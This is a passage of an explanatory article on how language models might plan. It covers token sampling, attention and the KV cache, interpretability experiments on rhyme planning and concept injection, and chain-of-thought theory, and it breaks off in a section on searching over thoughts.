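# How language models plan: written reasoning, retrieval, world models, training, and what persists between tokens

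## How a language model writes, and where a plan could be kept

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and returns a probability for every short piece of text that could come next. A program around the network picks one piece, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. This cycle produces all of the model's output, from a one-word answer to a long computer program. Each cycle adds only the next piece, yet language models can carry out tasks in which the early steps make sense only because of later ones. Researchers disagree about whether a plan exists somewhere while the model works on such a task and, if it does, where.

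### One sentence, piece by piece

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly match whole words. Words in other languages break into more pieces, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. In their running example, the network runs on "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", the network next runs on "So long and thanks for all" and assigns "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. A round or two later, the text may read "So long and thanks for all the fish".

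Picking a token from the probabilities is called sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. A plain random draw would pick "the" about a third of the time. Top-k sampling draws from only the k most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities. With k = 2, "all" and "the" remain, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, so a share of 90% would also include "your". Sampling happens outside the network. Once the program has drawn "the", every later run of the network starts from a text with "the" in it.

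One run through the network is called a forward pass. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, according to an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other positions into each position's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The vectors computed along the way are called the model's activations, or hidden states.

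Attention needs a closer look, because it is the only step in which one position can affect another. Take the text "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To continue well, the network needs the vector at "it" to draw on both "chicken" and "road". So each layer computes three further vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the layer compares the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

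$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the numbers in a workable range. The condition *j* ≤ *i* means no position uses information from later positions.

A model's context window is the text it can read when it produces the next token. Current windows hold tens or hundreds of thousands of words, sometimes more. Text that has dropped out of the window doesn't affect the next token unless something puts it back.

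### The cache, and the one-way traffic between layers

Adding "all" to the sentence changes nothing at the five earlier positions, because each position can use information only from itself and the positions before it. The keys and values at those five positions therefore don't depend on later tokens (*Lexico*, 2024), so the program can store them and compute only the new position. This store is called the KV cache, for keys and values. It leaves out old queries because the attention formula for the newest position uses no query except that position's own (*Tensor Methods for Language Models*, 2026).

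The KV cache saves time but uses memory. *Stateful KV Cache Management for LLMs* (2025) calculates that Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, needs about 1 GiB for 2,048 tokens, or half a mebibyte per token.

The cache holds far more than the words themselves, including information the model has not written down, but a program can normally discard it and rebuild it from the text. This works because the same tokens, sent through the same weights, give the same keys and values (up to small numerical differences). The blog post *KV Cache Invalidation* explains that deleting one token from the middle of a conversation changes the hidden states at every later position, so everything cached from that point on has to be recomputed. To put something in the cache that the text does not imply, an experimenter has to change the model's internal state directly. *Latent Introspection* (2026) does this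 by adding a vector to the activations while the model processes a first turn of conversation, then removing the vector and asking the model about it in the next turn. Any trace of the added concept can then reach the answer only through the cache.

How far an activation can travel depends on the layer that produced it. *Turbo Connection* (2026) writes the standard design as a formula, in which $h_l^{(i)}$ is the vector at position *i* after layer *l*:

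$$h_l^{(i)} = \mathrm{Layer}_l\left(h_{l-1}^{(i)};\; h_{l-1}^{(0)}, \ldots, h_{l-1}^{(i-1)}\right)$$

Each layer reads the layer directly below it, at its own position and at earlier ones, so information never moves down to a lower layer. Suppose that at the word "for", layer 40 of 126 computes a vector that encodes "this will end in *fish*". Layers 41 and above can use that vector at every later position, but layers 1 to 40 cannot, however long the sentence grows. No layer sits above the top one to read its result, so that result can affect the rest of the text only through the token that the program samples, which enters the next forward pass at the bottom.

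Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) quantify this return path in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. The cache holds half a mebibyte per token, but that much wider channel only leads upward. In the example above, "all" passes back to the bottom, but the 0.33 for "the" does not.

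The restriction has measurable effects. Tirosh and her colleagues have a stake in finding them, since the whole purpose of their design is to lift the restriction, but their test is clean.

Tirosh and colleagues gave small two-layer networks a starting arrangement of five objects and a series of reshufflings, and asked for the final arrangement. A standard network, even with eight times the training, solved series of up to six reshufflings and was at chance from twelve on. Another network of the same depth fed its ranking of likely next tokens back to the bottom layer and had learned from a recurrent teacher. It solved every length up to the sixteen used in training and reached 96% at thirty-two. These networks had only 2 million parameters, and the largest language model in the same work had 1 billion. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) and *Turbo Connection* also add paths from higher layers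 to lower ones. All three designs differ from the standard transformer, in which a chain of dependent steps that the model does not write down can be no longer than its stack of layers. Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer and passes through the whole stack, so writing can give the model extra computation.

### What counts as planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a goal. For example, a woman needs to draw cash at the bank, collect a coat from a cleaner that takes only cash, and return a library book. In the start state, she has no cash, the coat is at the cleaner's and the book is in her bag. The goal is to have the coat at her home and the book on the library's shelf. Only three of the six possible orders work, because she must go to the bank before the cleaner. If the cleaner is nearest and she always goes to the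 nearest place next, she will get there without cash and be unable to pay for the coat. Going to the bank achieves neither part of the goal and is worth doing only because it lets her pay the cleaner later, so a planner has to take that later step into account before choosing the first one.

A language model's actions may be tokens, sentences, or calls to outside tools such as a search engine. Planning is hard to study because a good sequence of actions does not prove that it was planned. A person who goes to the bank first every Saturday out of habit also comes home with the coat. Likewise, a model trained on text about thousands of similar errands may produce the right order without considering any alternative.

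### Four places for a plan

A language model could keep a plan in any of four places, which differ in how long their contents last and in who can read them.

| Place | How long it lasts | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, including the KV cache | One forward pass; keys and values stay until the program drops the cache | Later positions, at higher layers only; researchers with access to the model's internals, in part |
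| Text in the context | Until it leaves the context window | Every later forward pass, from the bottom layer up; anyone who has the transcript |
| An external store, such as a file or database | Across conversations, until someone deletes it | People and programs at any time; the model once a program copies the item into its context |
| The weights | Until further training changes them | The model, in every forward pass; people only with great difficulty |

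Surveys of memory in language models classify it differently. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) has three kinds: weights, a working memory tied to the context window, and external storage. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, group the KV cache with the weights as "parametric memory" because both are internal to the model. *MemOS* (2025) and *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) separate the cache from the weights and call it activation memory. This separation is more useful for questions about plans, because the weights remain after a session ends and the cache may not. Separating text from activations, which a single "working memory" combines, is also useful because a plan can be inspected if it is written in text but not if it is held in activations.

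Activations are a more plausible place to keep a plan than the phrase "next-token prediction" suggests. Training adjusts the weights to improve predictions at every position in a text, and later positions use the activations at earlier ones through attention. Training therefore pushes the activations at "for" to help predict "fish" as well as "all". *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes this point in general terms. Activations are hard to read from outside, however. One common tool, the logit lens, takes a vector from a middle layer, applies the matrix meant for the top layer and shows which words score highest. Training doesn't prepare the middle layers for that matrix, so the method works only some of the time.

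In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) distinguishes the token history, which later forward passes read, from the characters on a user's screen, which they do not. Written reasoning can affect later computation as tokens in that history. But the reasoning may be wrong, or later computation may not use it, so the model does not necessarily follow a plan it has written out.

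A plan kept in an external store may also have no effect on the output, for example if no program opens the file. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) counts documents and databases as part of a model's memory only when they enter the generation loop and reproducibly influence the output. External stores do offer more control. Han and colleagues rate external memory strongest on tracking where an item came from, who may use it and whether it has been deleted, and they rate memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion.

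Training can put planning skills into the weights, such as knowing to get cash before visiting a shop that takes only cash. A particular plan, such as "bank, cleaner, library, this afternoon", is different from a skill. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in the chapter on large language models, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. So when a user brings a new set of errands, the plan for them has to be kept in the activations, the text or an outside store, however much the weights contribute to making it. Routines are a partial exception, because the weights may hold a fixed procedure that the model has gone through often enough in training.

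### Kept, or worked out again

Two people set out on the three errands. Anna has written the order on a card and looks at it at every door. Ben has no card, so at every door he checks what he is carrying and what remains to be done, then decides where to go next. Anna has a persistent plan, recorded once and consulted at later steps, while Ben has a reconstructed plan, inferred again each time from his situation. ("Again" can mean three different things in a language model, but this simple contrast is enough for now.) They may well walk the same route, so an observer would learn little by watching them. The observer would learn more by swapping two lines on the card, which would make Anna do the errands in the wrong order but wouldn't affect Ben.

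The same method works on a model that writes out its reasoning. Boman proposes comparing the model's answers after its own written steps, correct steps supplied by the experimenter, slightly corrupted steps, and irrelevant text of equal length. If corrupting a step changes what follows, the later computation was using that step. A plan that exists only in activations is much harder to test, because the experimenter has to find it before altering it.

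There are five main views of where the capacity for many-step tasks comes from, and a person can hold more than one of them. The first is that models plan inside their activations, representing what is to come before they write any of it. The second is that the capacity comes from chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action. The third is that long tasks need external memory, a store of plans and records outside the model from which a program fetches what the current step requires. The fourth is that dependable planning requires an explicit world model, which predicts the state that follows from a given state and action, or a separate planning program that can search through such predictions. The fifth is that fine-tuning, further training that changes the weights, is the way to make a model plan well without outside help.

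## The view that models plan inside their activations

On this view, a model can represent a word several tokens before writing it, and that representation influences the words in between. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change the activations and check whether the later text changes to match. Before those experiments, researchers had studied the more basic question of how much training shapes activations to serve later tokens.

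### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

By 2024, several groups had used probes, small auxiliary models that read information off another model's activations, to predict tokens beyond the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations for why this works. Under *pre-caching*, the network computes information for a later position to use, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to be useful at later positions.

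The difference shows up in the training signal. Training changes the weights along the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the prediction error (the loss) most. Treat the copy of the weights at each position *i* as separate, and write $\ell_j$ for the loss at position *j*. The gradient is then a double sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

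The terms with *i* = *j* push each position towards predicting its own next token. The terms with *i* < *j* encourage pre-caching by pushing each position towards computing things that help later positions. Wu and colleagues removed the *i* < *j* terms and called this myopic training. A myopic model still reads earlier activations through attention, but its training has not shaped those activations for later use. The "myopia gap", a myopic model's extra loss, therefore measures how much pre-caching matters.

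To see whether transformers can pre-cache at all, they invented a task that is very hard without it. At each position the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin flip $z_n$, which comes up 1 with probability *p*. The correct output is

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the coin shows 0, the network only has to repeat the current number. When it shows 1, the output depends on the sines of the previous ten numbers, which are too much for a two-layer network to compute all at once. The network can do this if each position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer, even though the sine is not used at that position, and a later position adds up ten of these sines in the second layer.

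| Probability *p* that a position needs the sum | Loss, myopic training | Loss, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.096 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 1.0 | 1.26 | 0.0074 |

These losses are divided by *p*, and a network that always outputs zero scores 1.26. In the top row, where *p* is 0.01, about nine in ten of the sines never get used, yet ordinary training still produced a network that computes them. Probes found each position's own sine after the first layer and the previous ten sines after the second.

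The gap was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a network with no access to earlier positions. The myopic network therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for a small model. In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested.

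*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another cause, circuit sharing, that neither hypothesis covers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that training builds because it helps at position 40 will also run at position 10, where it may serve no purpose. Rofin et al. trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello and studied how it came to represent squares with no bearing on the next legal moves. Their 95% interval for the contribution of pre-caching was 0.55 to 3.05, compared with 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing on the same scale. So an activation can carry information that the next token doesn't need even if training didn't put it there for later use.

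Planning is compatible with the breadcrumbs hypothesis because a plan can help a model predict the very next token. If a model is about to write "an accountant", a representation of "accountant" helps it choose "an" over "a", so even myopic training would favour having one. The size of the myopia gap therefore can't settle whether models plan, and neither can a successful probe. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, though the task requires no planning. The paper argues that a claim of planning needs evidence about what a representation causes.

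### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced the best-known evidence of this kind. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers expected the model to improvise the line word by word and, on reaching the last word, pick one that rhymed with "grab it" and suited a text about carrots and hunger. To check, they used an auxiliary network that imitates the model's internal computation with *features*, patterns of activation that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sound or a word. This let them trace which features had contributed to "rabbit".

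Much of the computation behind the last word of the second line traced back to the line break, before that line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn promoted the last word several tokens later. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons.

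The researchers had traced this path through an imitation of the model, so they tested it by intervening on the model's own activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, dropping the simile as well as the word "rabbit". They also tried adding a "green" feature from another poem while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", at one token after another. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break.

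The researchers then injected planned words into 25 other randomly chosen poems, and in 70% of cases the line ended with the injected word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" gave "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" gave a line about the path of a lone white rabbit. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" gave a line that ended in "a timid hare", so the feature may carry some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling.

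A change at the line break rearranged the middle of the sentence to suit a new ending, which should not have happened if the model had been improvising. The evidence is still narrow. The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, since Claude's weights are private.

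### A simpler test on 23 open models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. They divide planning into two stages. In *forward planning*, the model forms a representation that encodes some property of a later goal word. In *backward planning*, it uses that representation to produce the words that come before the goal. They call planning *implicit* if the representation is in the activations and *explicit* if the model writes it out. They count planning as successful only if the representation causally affects the goal word and the words in between make the goal word more likely.

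Their method needs no auxiliary network. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ing" or "-ight", with 85 lines per family for building the intervention and 20 for testing it. To push a model from family $C_1$ to family $C_2$, they computed a steering vector:

$$s_{C_1 \to C_2}^{(l,i)} = m \left( \bar{x}_i^{(l)}(C_2) - \bar{x}_i^{(l)}(C_1) \right), \qquad m = 1.5$$

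Here $\bar{x}_i^{(l)}(C)$ is the average activation at layer *l* and position *i* over the lines of family *C*. Subtracting one average from the other removes most of what the two sets of lines share and leaves the difference in rhyme. The multiplier *m* makes the effect more consistent.

Maar and colleagues added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line without further steering, so any effect on its ending had to come from the change at that token. For example, Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

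The researchers tested 23 models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they had rhymed correctly without steering. The exceptions were the models that were worst at rhyming, such as the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 before instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. For each model, the researchers used whichever layer and position gave the largest effect, so the rates are best cases.

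Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found a single feature that responds to words ending in "-ight". It is also active at the line break after the first line of an "-ight" couplet, when the rhyme is still to come, but not after the second line. When they used this feature and a similar one for "-eep" to steer a couplet about hearts that "softly weep" towards "-ight", the second line ended in that rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

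A change in the last word shows only forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from a finished second line, deleted the first line, and had the model complete what was left. One such fragment was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick" and followed a line ending in "brick". Although nothing in the remaining text called for a rhyme, all 23 models completed such fragments with the original rhyme family more often than chance. They completed fragments of steered lines with the new rhyme family at close to the same rate, so steering had changed the body of the line as well as its ending.

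Maar and colleagues also found part of the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B. Each layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, and two heads in layers 30 and 31 read from the last word of the first line and from the line break. The researchers ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of these two heads with those produced under steering, a technique called activation patching. In four couplets, this alone recovered between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering on the next word. However, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a separate patching study, distinguishes positions where a probe can detect a plan from positions that causally drive it.

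The researchers also tested questions, since rhyme could be a special case. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered the model from one answer to the other before it began to reply. In every model, this shifted the balance between "a" and "an" toward the article that fits the new noun, before the noun had appeared.

Results were weaker on a harder question, in which Gemma 3 27B had to continue from "Now there" to say how many keys remained after 4 of 7 were lost. Steering made it write "is" in 93% of attempts and "1" in 58%. When the researchers typed "is" themselves, the model never went on to write "1", so the steering must have changed something about the answer as well as the verb. But across all the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. When the answer was 1, steering often changed the verb to "are"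 but never changed the number.

### Where the two studies of open models part

Hanna and Ameisen tested five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it shows both forward and backward planning. On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the two smallest models always preferred "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero reduced its accuracy on "an". Amplifying them in examples that a model had got wrong raised its accuracy sharply. The features had almost no effect where the right article was "a", which is more common and seems not to depend on them.

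The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also had such features and responded to the same interventions, though their unaided answers were worse. Hanna and Ameisen call these nascent planning mechanisms.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in couplets than Maar and colleagues did. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models use the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with an ordinary rhyming rate of about 60%. The change also altered the words leading up to the rhyme. But when Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word and had the model fill it in again, with the rhyme features still changed, the new rhyme was no more likely after the line written for it than after the original line.

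The studies probably disagree partly because their tests differ. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which could produce the rhyme whatever the second line contained and so hide a modest contribution from its words. Maar and colleagues also count any rate above chance as evidence, which is a less demanding standard. The two results are consistent if these models do write towards a rhyme, but only weakly. Both studies find that planning increases with model size.

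### Holding a word in mind

A plan for a longer task would have to last beyond the line in which the model formed it. Two other Anthropic studies show that an internal state can influence what a model writes later or stay active while the model writes about something else.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which experimenters put the out-of-place word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, as if the model had written it, and asked about it in the next turn. The model answered that the word was an accident. When the experimenters also added a vector for "bread" to the activations before the inserted reply, the model answered that the word was intended. The inserted word was the same in both runs, so the difference in the answers must have come from the earlier activations.

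In a separate test, the researchers asked the model to write a given sentence while "thinking about" an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Its activations during the sentence moved towards the vector for that word. When they told the model not to think about the word, the shift was smaller but still above the baseline. The result held in every Claude model tested, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1.

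The models' reports on their internal states were much less dependable. When the researchers injected a concept into Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and asked whether they noticed anything unusual, the models detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even at a suitable layer and strength. Without an injection, the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. Instead of reading a middle layer as if it were the top one, it first estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would affect the top layer, at the same position *t* and at later positions *t′*, averaged over a thousand prompts:

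$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then by the usual output matrix gives a list of words that the activation tends to make more likely, now or later. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and it wrote only the numbers. As it wrote, the lens showed "thoughts" and "consciousness" in the middle layers, along with "halfway" and "done", neither of which appears in the prompt or the reply.

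"Halfway" is the closest thing in these experiments to a marker of progress through a task. It doesn't prove that the model stored a plan to count to five, because the model could work out how far the count has got from the instruction and the numbers written so far. When the researchers suppressed all the representations that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. These representations therefore seem to matter for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. The lens covers only single-token words, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

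### A word or a rhyme, not a project

Researchers who defend this view don't claim that models hold long plans in their activations. Maar and colleagues describe the planning they found as simple and heuristic, and note that rhyming the next line takes only limited planning ability. Even for rhymes, the plan is often vague. When they steered between two rhyming words, "night" and "light", the probability of a given word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The smaller model's plan seems to specify a sound more than a particular word.

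Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their 14-billion-parameter model. Some of its features prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. They expect larger models to learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks. They also found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets. Maar and colleagues likewise found that the heads that carry the rhyme contribute little to answering questions.

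None of these experiments gave a model a task like the three errands, where an early step makes sense only because of a later one and steps can go wrong. In the couplet experiments, the plans extended no further than the end of the next line.

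## The view that written reasoning does the planning

On this view, a model makes plans that extend beyond a line of verse by writing out its reasoning. A model that has to order three errands can write "cash first, because the cleaner takes only cash", and every later forward pass can use those words. There is strong evidence that a chain of thought improves answers. It is less clear that the planning happens in the written steps, because a model might settle on its answer before writing them, or reach it through a different computation from the one they describe.

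### Scratchpads and worked examples

By 2021, language models could write simple programs but often failed to predict what those programs would output, and GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that models failed partly because they had to answer straight away, since a single forward pass gives a hard sum no more computation than an easy one. The researchers trained models to write their working first, in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the training text adds 9 and 7, records 6 with a carry of 1, adds 2, 5 and the carry to get 8, and then gives 86.

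Nye and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters to add numbers of up to eight digits. Above a certain size, the models with a scratchpad could add, while those without one failed at every size. On numbers of nine and ten digits, the scratchpad models kept improving with size and the others failed completely. A 137-billion-parameter model also predicted the output of simple Python programs better when it first wrote out each executed line and the values of the variables (41.5% correct, up from 20%). But with only 374 human-written programs to learn from, the model got 5% correct with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

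A scratchpad works as a memory and as a source of extra computation. Once "6, carry 1" is in the text, later forward passes can read it, so the activations don't have to hold the carry. Each written token also brings another forward pass, so a longer sum gets more computation. Nye and colleagues also expected writing to limit the small errors that can grow over many steps, since a written 6 is exact but a vector that represents 6 may be slightly off.

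*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect without any training. The prompt contained eight worked problems, with the reasoning in ordinary sentences, followed by a new problem. One new problem concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Including the reasoning more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Another worked example in the paper was a plan for a robot that had to fetch something that isn't a fruit. It names an energy bar and then lists the actions: find the bar, pick it up, find the user, put the bar down.

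According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" can be enough to start a chain of thought without worked examples.

Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method mattered. In one test, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, which gave it extra tokens without any content. In another, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as giving the answer directly, so the model needed to write meaningful steps before the answer to do better.

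In these experiments, the method helped only models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

### What one forward pass can compute

Computer scientists describe the limits of a single pass by modeling the computation as a circuit of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips its input. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Each gate on that path can't compute its output until the one before it has.

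The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input. A gate may read any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length *n*, such as *n*³. These circuits are good at computations that can be done in parallel, including counting, which majority gates make easy. They seem to be bad at problems in which each step needs the result of the one before.

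Like a TC⁰ circuit, a transformer's forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and it computes many positions in parallel. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce any single pass if the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, the context length is at most polynomial in *n*, and the numbers inside the network have a precision of about log *n* bits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

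A model can still do some planning in a single pass. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small transformer that other researchers had trained to find paths through a tree. The model worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer, and used a one-step lookahead when it ran out of layers.

Written steps remove the fixed limit on depth. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the main result of Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). If the number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, and precision is again about log *n* bits, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical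 model of a computer.

The proofs use the written tokens to record the steps of a Turing machine, which has an internal state and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each pass of the transformer has to compute only one step, which it records as a token. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the head's position, looks up the last symbol written there, and applies the machine's rule.

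Two other papers reached related conclusions. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng et al., 2023) showed that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the steps, whereas one that answers directly would have to grow extremely fast with the length of the problem. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) found that written steps let a transformer with few layers solve step-by-step problems even if its numerical precision stays fixed.

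These results have two limits. Most specialists believe that some problems in P lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The theorems also concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which may be very different from what a trained model computes.

### Five cups and ten swaps

Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups at two places, ten times over. The question is where each cup ends up. A model that writes the new order after every swap would produce something like this:

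| Swap | Places exchanged | New order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | B C A E D |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | A C B E D |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | A C E B D |
| 6 | 2 and 5 | A D E B C |
| 7 | 1 and 4 | B D E A C |
| 8 | 3 and 5 | B D C A E |
| 9 | 2 and 4 | B A C D E |
| 10 | 1 and 5 | E A C D B |

The model can work out each row from the row above it and one swap, so row 10 is no harder than row 1. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that seem suited to this work. These "iteration heads" attend to the last written result, for example "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

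Without the table, the model has to work out "E A C D B" from the list of swaps in one pass. The result depends on the order of the swaps. Doing swap 2 before swap 1, for example, would put C, A and B in the first three places instead of B, C and A. Counting the swaps isn't enough, because an even number still leaves 60 of the 120 possible arrangements.

If each layer carried out one swap, the network would need ten layers. It can use fewer by merging consecutive swaps in pairs. One round of merging turns the ten swaps into five reshufflings, the next turns five into three, and two more leave a single reshuffling of the whole row. So four rounds are enough for ten swaps, and ten rounds for about a thousand. The theory allows ten swaps in a single pass, but it implies, if the conjecture holds, that any fixed number of layers will be too few for some longer list.

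He and colleagues measured where this happens in small trained networks. They used sequences of random reshufflings of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. In one pass, a two-layer network could track only about 8 reshufflings, even though training supplied the correct running result at every position. Four layers reached about 30, and eight layers about 110. Ten swaps should therefore be within reach of a trained four-layer network. Networks that had learned to write the running result solved every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about what guessing among 60 would give.

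Large language models did much worse than their depth allows. In a study by He and colleagues, Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters received the same problem in words, as a series of rotations of an object. With a full chain of thought, the largest got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. Without one, no model exceeded 3% at any length, and they did equally badly on two easier versions that a single pass can in principle solve at any length. So a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. These models have probably never learned to do this kind of tracking without writing it out, which breaks it into steps they have learned.

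### Searching over thoughts, and acting between them

A chain of thought follows a single line of reasoning, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common pattern in which the later steps stay consistent with the mistake and reinforce it. In the errands example, a model might write "the cleaner is nearest, so start there" and then plan a sensible route from the cleaner to the bank without reconsidering the first choice.

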